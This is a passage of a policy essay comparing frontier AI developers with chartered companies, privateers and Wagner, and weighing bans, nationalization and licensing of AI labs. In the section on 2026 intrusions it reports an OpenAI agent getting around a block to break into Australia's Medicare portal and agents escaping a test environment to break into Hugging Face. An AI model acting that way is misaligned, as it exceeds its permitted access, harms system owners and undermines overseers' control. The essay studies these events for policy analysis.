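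| Hudson's Bay Company government | American expansion | Absorption, with payment | 1 (1869–1870) | Deed of surrender | The trading company |
| Royal Niger Company | Fear of war with France | Absorption, with payment | 1 (1899–1900) | Revoked charter | The trading company |
| Wagner | A struggle with the defense ministry | Absorption | 2 (2023–2025) | Compulsory contracts | Africa Corps |
| Security companies | Shootings of civilians in Iraq | Regulated licensing | Still licensed | Clients' contracts, industry code | The whole industry |
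| American cyber contractors | Losses to foreign criminals | Regulated licensing | Still licensed | Approval of each operation | The whole program |

The durations depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from the act of 1858, the takeover of the East India Company's armies took three years instead of eighty-eight. The table therefore gives no general estimate of how long a state needs to end a private force.

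### Which explanation fits which case

Spanish complaints made Jamaica's governor recall his captains in 1716, which fits the accountability theory. But London did little until its own merchants asked for protection the following year. Mabee explains this better by arguing that Britain tolerated Atlantic piracy while it mostly hurt rivals, but lost patience when it hurt British trade.

*A Few More Sovereignties* draws a different lesson from Thomson, that governments could treat pirates as the enemies of all nations only after they had given up privateering. But Britain was already hanging pirates in 1722, and it kept licensing privateers until the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

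Accountability explains many of the complaints about privateering but not its abolition. In 1780, after Britain had seized two Russian ships carrying hemp and flax, Catherine II declared that neutral ships could trade freely along the coasts of countries at war. Denmark, Sweden and other neutrals joined her and promised to defend the principle by force if necessary. They revived this alliance in 1800. Such protests led at most to tighter rules for privateers. Thomson herself writes that privateering ended permanently only when Britain, the greatest naval power, came to see it as a problem.

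This counts against her view that no dominant power made the rules, and it supports Lemnitzer's account of the Declaration of Paris. She can fairly reply that Britain had to make concessions to neutrals to get the agreement, and that the United States still refused it. Britain was probably powerful enough to decide when the ban came, but had to bargain over what it conceded in return.

Domestic politics best explains why states stopped hiring regiments, since revolutionaries in France and reformers in Prussia acted for their own reasons. It explains less well why countries with such different politics ended up with similar armies. Imitation of France, and later of Prussia, must explain that similarity.

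The accountability explanation fits the neutrality laws best. In the Genêt affair, the United States gave in to British complaints although it was weak and many of its citizens sympathized with France. The *Alabama* award held Britain, a much stronger state, accountable on the same principle. The Latin American laws fit less well, because most had little to do with a nearby war.

Thomson also attributes the decline of the East India Company's sovereignty mainly to international politics. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that the Company's confusing mix of powers caused difficulties "in all negotiations with foreign nations". It ruled Bombay under the Crown, Madras by grant from Indian rulers, and Bengal by conquest. Parliament asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all these territories in 1813, and France and the Netherlands recognized it by treaty the next year.

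The dates suggest a smaller role for foreign governments. Parliament's first demands on the Company, in 1767, were mostly about its revenues, and the final transfer followed a rebellion. The Company kept its armies from the treaties of 1814 until the act of 1858 without losing this foreign recognition. Other governments needed to know who was responsible for India but did not need the Crown to own the regiments. Being accountable to other states may explain why governments took over decisions about force, but it gave them much less reason to take over the forces themselves.

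The Hudson's Bay Company gave up governing its territory because of a different kind of foreign pressure. Britain feared that the United States would take the western prairies. In 1866 armed Irish Americans, known as Fenians, gathered on the Canadian border and briefly invaded, hoping to free Ireland by attacking British territory. Britain did not want to defend the west, and neither the company nor the Canadian province could afford to. The pressure came from rivalry between states, since no foreign state was holding Britain responsible for anything the company had done.

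The Royal Niger Company is a much better example of entanglement. Ministers ended its charter partly because they feared its officers would start a war with France. But the British South Africa Company went on governing Rhodesia until 1923, even though Jameson's raid had caused a serious international dispute. Britain had no cheap replacement for the company's administration, which suggests that entanglement leads to withdrawal only when a government is ready to bear the cost of taking over.

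### What these cases cannot show

Thomson acknowledges that the end of private violence is a "single case". Privateers, mercenaries and companies shared sailors, investors and wars, so we cannot treat them as independent cases. Britain was also involved in every historical case in the table, as the licensing state, the state that complained or the leading buyer, so some of what looks like a general pattern may be specific to Britain.

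States also copied one another. Britain applied its 1870 act to the whole empire, so the colonies that adopted it add little evidence about why governments restrict foreign service. The forty-nine states on Thomson's list did not all decide independently either.

The explanations overlap as well. Britain was both the dominant naval power and the state best able to do without privateers, so its behavior in 1856 fits two theories about equally well. Capacity may also have affected when foreign complaints worked. London wanted to act because of pressure from the Mughal emperor, and the navy could spare ships for Madagascar in 1699 because a war with France had just ended.

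A more serious problem is that most of the historical cases were included because the state eventually succeeded in ending the private force. To test the accountability theory, we also need to know how often private forces caused trouble and kept their licences. The company that attacked Hormuz kept its army for more than two centuries. The Hudson's Bay Company fired on the navy and went on governing its territory for another 129 years. European states paid the Barbary rulers for generations without ending the raids. If we counted every quarrel of this kind, withdrawing a licence would probably look unusual.

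Revolutionary France abolished its foreign regiments without being forced to by complaints from their home states, so a dispute with another state was not necessary for withdrawal. The cases suggest only that such disputes made withdrawal more likely, especially where the government had another way to get the work done.

### Whether the trend has reversed

States never completely ended private force. Thomson counted eighteen states that employed foreigners in their regular armies in the 1980s, and the United Arab Emirates relied on them almost entirely. Most laws against foreign service allowed governments to authorize it. She thought the Cold War had weakened enforcement further and called the American and British laws "virtually dead letters". Governments had restricted the market for private force, but they could therefore reopen it to the private military companies of the 1990s without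 changing many laws.

In Thomson's terms, these companies mostly belong with the privateers, because a state decides to use force and a private party owns the means. American cyber contractors would belong there too, though they are supervised more closely than privateer captains were. Private ownership and hiring have returned, but private decisions to go to war remain rare, and governments treat them harshly, as Simon Mann's arrest and the breakup of Wagner after its mutiny show. The state's monopoly on force survives by Weber's definition, which allows others to use force with the state's permission.

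The return of deniability is a greater challenge to Thomson's theory. Russia denied any connection with Wagner for years, as James I's advisers had suggested he do with the Virginia Company. If states reliably held one another responsible for private violence, the denial should have helped Russia little. It seems to have remained useful at least where other governments lacked proof or had no good way to punish Russia.

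The American cyber program makes denial harder because officials must approve every operation in writing, although they may keep the approval secret. In a passage quoted in *A Few More Sovereignties*, Thomson contrasts citizens, whose rights are fairly fixed, with subjects, whom a ruler could license as privateers one year and treat as pirates the next. The program leaves companies in the older position of subjects, because a company that breaks into a foreign computer is a government contractor if it has approval and may be committing a federal crime if it does not.

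The program could eventually offer a new test of the explanations. If accountability matters most, the government is likely to tighten or end the program after a serious complaint from a country whose computers a contractor has damaged. If capacity matters most, the companies are likely to keep their work until public cyber forces are large enough to replace them, even if other countries complain.

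## Whether frontier AI companies resemble the old licence holders

A frontier AI developer needs no official approval to build a system that can break into foreign computers, though an American cyber contractor needs approval before breaking into one. Since 2025 several writers have compared frontier AI developers with the East India Company, but they disagree about whom the companies threaten. Some worry about countries that depend on foreign AI, which would be in the position of eighteenth-century Bengal. Others worry about the companies' home governments, which would be in Britain's position. The comparison with Britain matters more for a state that wants to reclaim control. It fits fairly well on military value, less well on dependence, and badly on the right to use force.

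### Who draws the comparison

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes AI laboratories as supplying models to dependent countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse them. It argues that reliance on the technology lets the laboratories set norms and eventually deprives these countries of their "cognitive sovereignty", much as the Company moved from trade to government. The last step is the hardest to accept, because the Company came to rule Bengal by winning battles and collecting taxes, and a software supplier does neither.

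The political scientist Allison Stanger calls the private power of today's technology firms the "AI Raj". In an essay summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), she compared the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rapid entry of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency into American public life. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) applies the comparison to the frontier laboratories, which she says are colonizing humanity's accumulated knowledge. Her best example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model from the public and offer it to some 50 vetted partners. She accepts that the decision may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made it alone. That is a good objection, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with the Raj, since it would apply to any company making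 such a consequential decision.

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, made the fullest version of the argument in a 2026 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. He accepts that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, but argues that they control choke points in the world economy, buy political influence and increasingly affect wars. In 2022, for example, Musk declined to enable the Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple points out that the Company's directors at least had a charter and the Crown's backing when they made such decisions.

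Much of his evidence concerns SpaceX, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta, so it is less relevant to the companies that train frontier models. He also compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product. That is a poor measure of power, because market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in one year.

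The same history can support the opposite worry. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes technology firms as increasingly serving as instruments of American state power, as the Company once did for the Crown.

The most careful comparison is about space. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, identify five features that the chartered companies share with SpaceX. They suggest only in passing that the same forces could operate in AI. The last column below applies their five features to frontier AI developers:

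| Feature | SpaceX, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and state purposes | Launches for NASA and the military as well as itself | Similar: they sell to the public and the Pentagon |
| Legal vacuum | No international body can settle commercial disputes in space | Weak: they operate in countries with their own laws |
| Monopoly | Close to 80 percent of the mass launched into orbit in 2025 | Weak: several companies compete |
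| Blurred public and private roles | Governments depend on its communications network | Partial: some work is classified, and some executives are reserve officers |
| Rivalry between states | The American race with China | Similar |

Monopoly and the legal vacuum fit AI worst, and the argument about SpaceX depends heavily on both. Marcuzzi and Terzi hold that a government becomes dependent when one firm controls something the government cannot get elsewhere, in a place where the rules are unsettled. A government with several suppliers, all subject to some country's courts, is in a better position than Parliament was in the 1770s.

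### Military value and dependence

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI will be capable of weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, and that a few company executives or government officials could control it. This is a forecast, but the American military already pays for access to AI. According to Dalrymple, the Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In Thomson's terms, a private party owns the means, as privateers did.

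An AI company can also restrict how the state uses its product. Anthropic did classified government work but would not let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to permit "all lawful purposes", and the company refused. The president then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued.

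SpaceX had more leverage than Anthropic in a similar dispute. When President Trump threatened to cancel the company's government contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the Dragon capsule. Marcuzzi and Terzi say this would have effectively cut the American government off from the International Space Station. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government could turn to three other contractors. This suggests that the government depends more on the AI industry than on any one developer, although replacing a model already built into classified work may be slow and costly.

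Dalrymple also notes that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain the Company's violence, whereas the Trump administration intervened to remove limits that a company had placed on the use of force. A state that gains control of a private capability may therefore use it less cautiously than its owner did. Russia's takeover of Wagner did not make that force more restrained.

Britain also depended on the East India Company for money. Company stock supported the government's credit, and when the Company ran short of cash after the banking crisis of 1772, the state advanced it £1.4 million. Many members of Parliament had a personal interest in the Company's survival because they held its shares. Dalrymple puts the proportion at about 40 percent, while Marcuzzi and Terzi, citing his 2019 book, put it at nearly a quarter. AI companies have no comparable role in public finance. The largest technology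 firms spend heavily on politics, including a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, but a legislator who receives a donation has less at stake than one whose savings are in the company.

### The intrusions of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching medical spending during an internal test when it was blocked from certain information and found a way around the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor.

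OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach angered the government more than the loss of data did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament. The company's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, in a review of past agent activity, but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived.

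This was one of several such incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehavior by its agents the week before the Medicare announcement, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Medicare case resembles entanglement, because a private American company's system caused a dispute with a friendly government. But Australia's dispute was mainly with the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas Britain had complained to the American government about Genêt's privateers. The Mughal emperor's quarrel with the East India Company in the 1690s is a closer precedent, because he also held the company responsible and had power over its property. Australia can likewise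 regulate OpenAI's business in Australia without American help.

Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of an official review and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. He said AI companies would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, though the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) was only to "consider" such a duty. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, which is more discretion than an American privateer captain, who kept a sworn journal, had in 1812.

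The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offense of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The proposed offense resembles the "due diligence" standard from the *Alabama* case, except that it would hold the developer responsible instead of a government. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

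If this approach works, the United States will face less foreign pressure to control its developers than Thomson's theory would predict. A more harmful intrusion could change that, especially one into a country where the company has no business or property to penalize. After the incidents of 2026, American officials would also find it harder to say they had no warning.

### Differences that affect control

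Frontier AI developers have no licence to use force that a government could cancel. This makes reclaiming control harder at first, because the state must pass new rules before it can enforce them. Parliament could demand concessions each time the East India Company's charter came up for renewal, whereas an AI company's right to do business does not expire. But a developer has no sovereign powers to sell back, so a government would not have to compensate it for them, though it might have to pay for computers and other property.

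Frontier AI models are also harder to control because they are mainly civilian products. Few people outside the trade lost anything when privateering ended, but a ban on frontier models would affect businesses and households that use them for ordinary work. Britain could take over governing from the Hudson's Bay and Royal Niger companies and let them keep trading. An AI model's ordinary and harmful uses are harder to separate, because the programming skill that customers pay for also helps it find weaknesses in other people's computers. Developers can more easily restrict who uses a model than what it is used for, and Anthropic limited one model to vetted partners.

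A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. This makes absorption easier in one respect, since a government could copy a working model without taking it from the company. But prohibition is much harder, because no government can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the Union navy could blockade the ports that Confederate privateers needed. *The AI power paradox*, an essay from the early years of the boom, predicted that open versions of leading models would follow within two or three years, and they now appear sooner. Stanger notes that a chip for home computers, announced in May 2026, can run a model with 120 billion weights. Training and running the largest models still takes data centers, which are easier to find and inspect than files.

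Scarce expertise also makes a takeover harder. When the East India Company's European soldiers left, Britain could send other regiments, but a government that took over an AI laboratory could not so easily replace researchers who resigned. They could join a competitor or move abroad, with much better offers than Jamaica's privateers had when they went to Nassau. The small number of such experts does help a government that wants to recruit them. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta and OpenAI's product chief as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit, which gave it their advice but no control over their companies.

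Foreign rivals probably also make AI companies harder to control, but the states that chartered companies faced rivals too. England chartered its East India Company partly to keep the Dutch from monopolizing the spice trade. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments later avoided restraining such companies for fear of losing ground to competitors, and that the United States has the same reason to be lenient with SpaceX. Dalrymple's example of China shows that rivalry does not always prevent action. In 2020 China stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to start, and it later fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion. But neither company supplied the Chinese state with a military capability that was hard to replace, so China had less to lose than the United States might if it restrained its leading AI developers.

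The last difference is in the state's ability to run what it takes over. When Britain took over the Company's army in 1858, it already had its own experienced commanders and regiments serving beside the Company's. The American government buys its frontier models from private firms and would need their staff to keep improving them. This makes it harder for the government to absorb the firms, but it matters less for regulation, since an inspector needs to understand a model well enough to test it, not to build one.

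### Whether dangerous industries are the better comparison

Much of the evidence fits a comparison with regulated industries better. Governments have long let private companies make aircraft, chemicals and nuclear power, on condition that they accept inspections, report accidents and pay for the harm they do. Unlike privateers, these companies held no licence to attack anyone. The Medicare intrusion looks much more like an industrial accident than a privateer's raid, because OpenAI had not ordered it and apparently learned of it weeks later. Australia also responded as governments do after industrial accidents, with plans for compulsory reports, independent testing and a regulator. According to its review, companies that reported promptly were expected to receive some protection from penalties.

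Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* for strong oversight, transparent reporting and risk management, and their argument does not require developers to resemble an army. The New York Times editorial board's objection that AI companies "cannot be left to police themselves", quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), does not require this either, since the same could be said of a chemical manufacturer.

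The analogy with chartered companies may also do harm by suggesting that the government's main problem is a rival sovereign, when it may be an unsafe product. *Slopaganda* (2025) applies Adam Smith's attack on the East India companies to OpenAI and seven large technology firms, claiming that these firms direct the lawmaking and courts of entire countries. Smith objected to merchants who actually governed. Lobbying a legislature is a different kind of power, and rules on political spending would address it more directly than taking over a laboratory. A reader who expects AI companies to govern as the East India Company did might support a state takeover that put dangerous capabilities in fewer hands. Forethought warns that those hands could belong to officials as easily as to executives.

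*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) instead draws a comparison with the struggle over sovereign oil. That comparison may suit countries trying to gain control of computing on their own territory, but a laboratory may lose its ability to build the next model when its engineers leave, whereas an oil field stays in place.

The comparison with dangerous industries is strongest for accidents and ordinary commercial use. It is weaker for military use, because few regulated manufacturers both supply a general capability for attack and decide what the armed forces may do with it. The US Congress partly avoided this problem with nuclear technology by letting private companies own reactors under licence from 1954, while the government kept the weapons. The same AI model may serve both a hospital and a military command, so the government cannot divide ownership as easily.

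How closely a developer resembles the old licence holders therefore depends on what it does. A company that sells a programming assistant resembles a manufacturer. If the same company joined the American cyber program and used its agents to break into foreign systems with written approval, it would be much closer to a privateer. A foreign government whose computers it damaged would then have good reason to complain to Washington.

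## Prohibition, absorption or licensing of frontier AI developers

American politicians and AI companies have proposed versions of prohibition, absorption and licensing, the three responses states once used against private force. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026 but may soon try. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and plan a wave of AI bills for January, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). President Trump could veto them.

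### A ban or a cap

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for a similar pause and for an agency that could inspect laboratories and shut them down.

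Congress could impose such a ban by ordinary statute, and it would probably owe the companies little. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes property, but seldom when it forbids a harmful use of property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose trade it had outlawed. Developers would be much like privateer owners in 1856, who lost a line of business but kept their ships. A pause on development could also leave existing models available, so their current users would lose less than under a complete ban.

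In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed instead to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

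OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's scores, because they come from its internal code.

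The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Its proposal relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role, so it is closer to an industry code than a prohibition.

The Declaration of Paris was easier to draft and enforce than a ban on dangerous AI models would be. A state that broke the declaration could hardly hide it, because its privateers needed commissions and prize courts. A company can train a model in private, and nobody can predict exactly which training run will produce a superintelligence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that scientists cannot reliably judge how dangerous a model may become. They use this argument to oppose approving models one at a time, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to draft a ban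 that covers only the dangerous ones. A pause on all very large training runs would avoid this problem, because regulators can estimate computing power more easily than danger, but it would stop harmless work too.

### Whether exclusion could bind other states

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states, mainly China, would build advanced AI first. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air opinion piece hostile to him, reports that Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month this year. In November one of them came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence that China has caught up, but the result suggests that an American ban would not stop the technology for long.

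Supporters of a ban could reply that they want other countries to join it. Although the United States never signed the Declaration of Paris, the declaration weakened American privateering by closing foreign ports to privateers. States that banned superintelligence could try to exclude a country that refused to join.

Other countries could bar that country's models from their markets. This would hurt a company that depends on foreign sales, but it would do little to a laboratory that a government funds for its own use. A ban would also be expensive for the countries imposing it. Hot Air reports that American companies have come to depend on Chinese models that anyone can download, at as little as a thirtieth of the price.

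Amodei wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centers, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is closer to closing a port to privateers, because public and private laboratories both need chips. But smugglers get around such restrictions. In the May 2026 newsletter *AI #167*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the Nvidia chips smuggled into China at about 3 percent of the world's computing power. China can also make chips of its own, an option that a privateer captain without a port did not have.

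Exclusion could therefore slow a state that refused to join, but probably could not make it comply. The Declaration also depended on a bargain, in which Britain made concessions on neutral trade in return for the ban. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so his plan does not offer China what it most wants. According to Hot Air, a Chinese spokesman responded to his September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Offering chips in return for inspections would be closer to the bargain of 1856, although China could then use the chips to break the agreement.

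Inspection would therefore matter more than it did for privateering. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up work on technology that would let states verify an AI agreement without trusting one another. Until that technology exists, the objection about China remains strong, but it is an objection to a unilateral pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would favor a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, his disagreement with Sanders is mostly about diplomacy.

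### Taking a stake or taking control

Few proposals for absorption are as detailed. The journalist Spencer Ackerman has argued for nationalizing the companies. Trump has talked about government equity stakes in them, and press reports have mentioned a 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

The usual precedent for partial government ownership is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants, much of it already promised, into about 10 percent of the company's shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the Treasury part of the profits but little say over what the company trained. It could even weaken government control, because strict regulation might reduce the value of the government's shares. Members of Parliament who owned East India Company stock had the same conflict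 of interest.

A government that wants control of a company without buying it can ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese company. An AI developer that is not seeking approval for a merger has less reason to grant such a share.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders for national defense and fill them before other work. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in their dispute over limits on military use. It is doubtful whether the act could make a company supply something it does not produce, such as a model without its usual limits. The act also does not let the government seize the company. The original version included a power to requisition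 property, but Congress let this lapse in 1953.

The Pentagon chose the supply chain label instead. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued. These early rulings did not settle how far the government can punish a developer for refusing its terms.

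In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the steel mills. Within eight weeks, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute authorized the seizure and the Constitution did not give him the power to order it alone. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will.

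A president who seized an AI laboratory without a new statute would probably lose in court too. But a court could not reliably undo the copying of a model's weights the way it could return the steel mills to their owners, so a company would need a judge to act before the government made its copy.

### What a company would cost

If Congress did authorize a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation". Courts usually take this to mean fair market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. At that value, different degrees of absorption would cost roughly this much:

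| What the government acquires | At market value | With a 30 percent premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the shares | $75 billion | Not usual for a small stake |
| 10 percent, as at Intel | $150 billion | Not usual for a small stake |
| A bare majority | $750 billion | $975 billion |
| The whole company | $1.5 trillion | $1.95 trillion |

The premium is an assumption. Buyers normally have to pay more than the market price for control of a company, but a court setting compensation for a compulsory purchase might not include a premium. Even without one, the whole company would cost about a fifth of the federal government's annual spending, whereas Britain paid the Royal Niger Company less than 1 percent of its annual spending. If the federal government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be $67.5 billion a year.

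The purchase would also cover only one of several developers. Part of the $1.5 trillion is what investors think future models will be worth, and the government would lose much of that value if the researchers left.

Copying a model's weights and leaving the company in private hands would be much cheaper. The government would probably still have to pay something, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property whose taking requires compensation. A court would have to decide how much value the company lost through the copying. The government would also need staff who could maintain the model, and competitors' models might surpass it within months.

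### The danger of one executive

The American government has already restricted access to models it does not own. *AI #167* reports that the White House vetoed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. In the same piece, Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal power to do this. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. The company says it had about ninety minutes' warning and received no specifics.

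Government ownership would let the executive decide how a model is used as well as who may have it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a private company, whereas the president could dismiss the head of a public laboratory who refused the same order. A private refusal is only a weak check, since the Pentagon had three other contractors. But if the government owned every frontier laboratory, nobody outside its chain of command could refuse an order or use a comparable model to detect abuse. This would increase the danger of the coups that Forethought describes.

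Supporters of nationalization can answer that company executives also hold this power, and voters cannot remove them. They can point to the India act of 1858, which made one minister answerable to Parliament for an army that a company had run. Congress could go further by requiring its consent before certain military uses and placing inspectors in the laboratory.

That answer depends on Congress using its powers. The 1858 act still left ministers free to start a war before they told Parliament, and absorbing Wagner did not restrain it. A government that owned the AI laboratories would also regulate itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until critics persuaded Congress to split it up in 1974.

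Absorption is therefore hard to justify while several companies compete for the government's business. The case for it would be stronger if one developer had a dangerous capability that nobody else could supply and refused all outside control. Even then, before the president acquired the developer's model, Congress would need to decide who could order its use.

### Licensing

Most of the detailed proposals for licensing come from the companies that would need the licences. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026, which *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, compares to aircraft inspection. Outside experts would test advanced models for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would publish a risk report every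 six months and report serious security incidents to the agency within 15 days.

If the Medicare intrusion counted as a serious incident, a 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report it by 27 August, two weeks before the company told Australia. But the report would have gone to an American agency, so the framework would need a further rule to ensure that Australia was told.

Amodei's essay of 30 November extends the controls to models that a company trains and uses only internally. The proposals below come from InfoCom and Hot Air, and Anthropic's own measures come mainly from InfoCom:

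| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's voluntary version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required before training or internal use as well as release | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | By an agency or licensed third parties, with power to block | Outside testing before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier company | Evaluators already at work |
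| Speed limit | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors | Plans to try 14 days |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that pass capability limits without matching safeguards | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |

The speed limit is meant to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14 days about twenty-six. The rule would matter most if AI made research very fast, but it would limit only the number of generations, not how much each one improved on the last. This supports the complaint of Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, that the waiting periods are "too fast" and would still let the industry get dangerously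 close to full self-improvement.

Governments have gone less far than Amodei proposes, except in Europe:

- **Congress.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. A separate AI Kill Switch Act, filed in the House, would let the homeland security secretary order a model slowed, suspended or shut down.
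- **The states.** Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder describes all three as transparency measures, so their main effect is to make companies disclose risks.
- **The European Union.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, and restrict or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.
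- **The White House.** Six technology companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September. The Associated Press reported that he described it as an agreement to "self-police". It asks for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

The accord may still spread good practice, but a company can leave it when compliance becomes expensive. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company's retreat from its promises could endanger the public. The European rules are much stronger, but they apply only to models offered in the European market, so a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use in California. Amodei's rules on internal training would close that gap.

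A licence would also make inspections legally easier to require. The Supreme Court held in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that a law forcing an owner to admit outsiders can be a taking that requires compensation, but it made an exception for inspections that are a reasonable condition of a permit. Congress would therefore take less legal risk by requiring embedded evaluators as a condition of a licence than by imposing them as a separate duty.

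The American privateering rules of 1812 show that a government can closely control privately owned forces. But rulers who needed private ships sometimes relaxed their terms, and a government that relies on AI companies for its military lead might do the same. Under the security industry's code, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company was recertified because it behaved well or because the checks were weak, and licensing AI developers could create the same problem.

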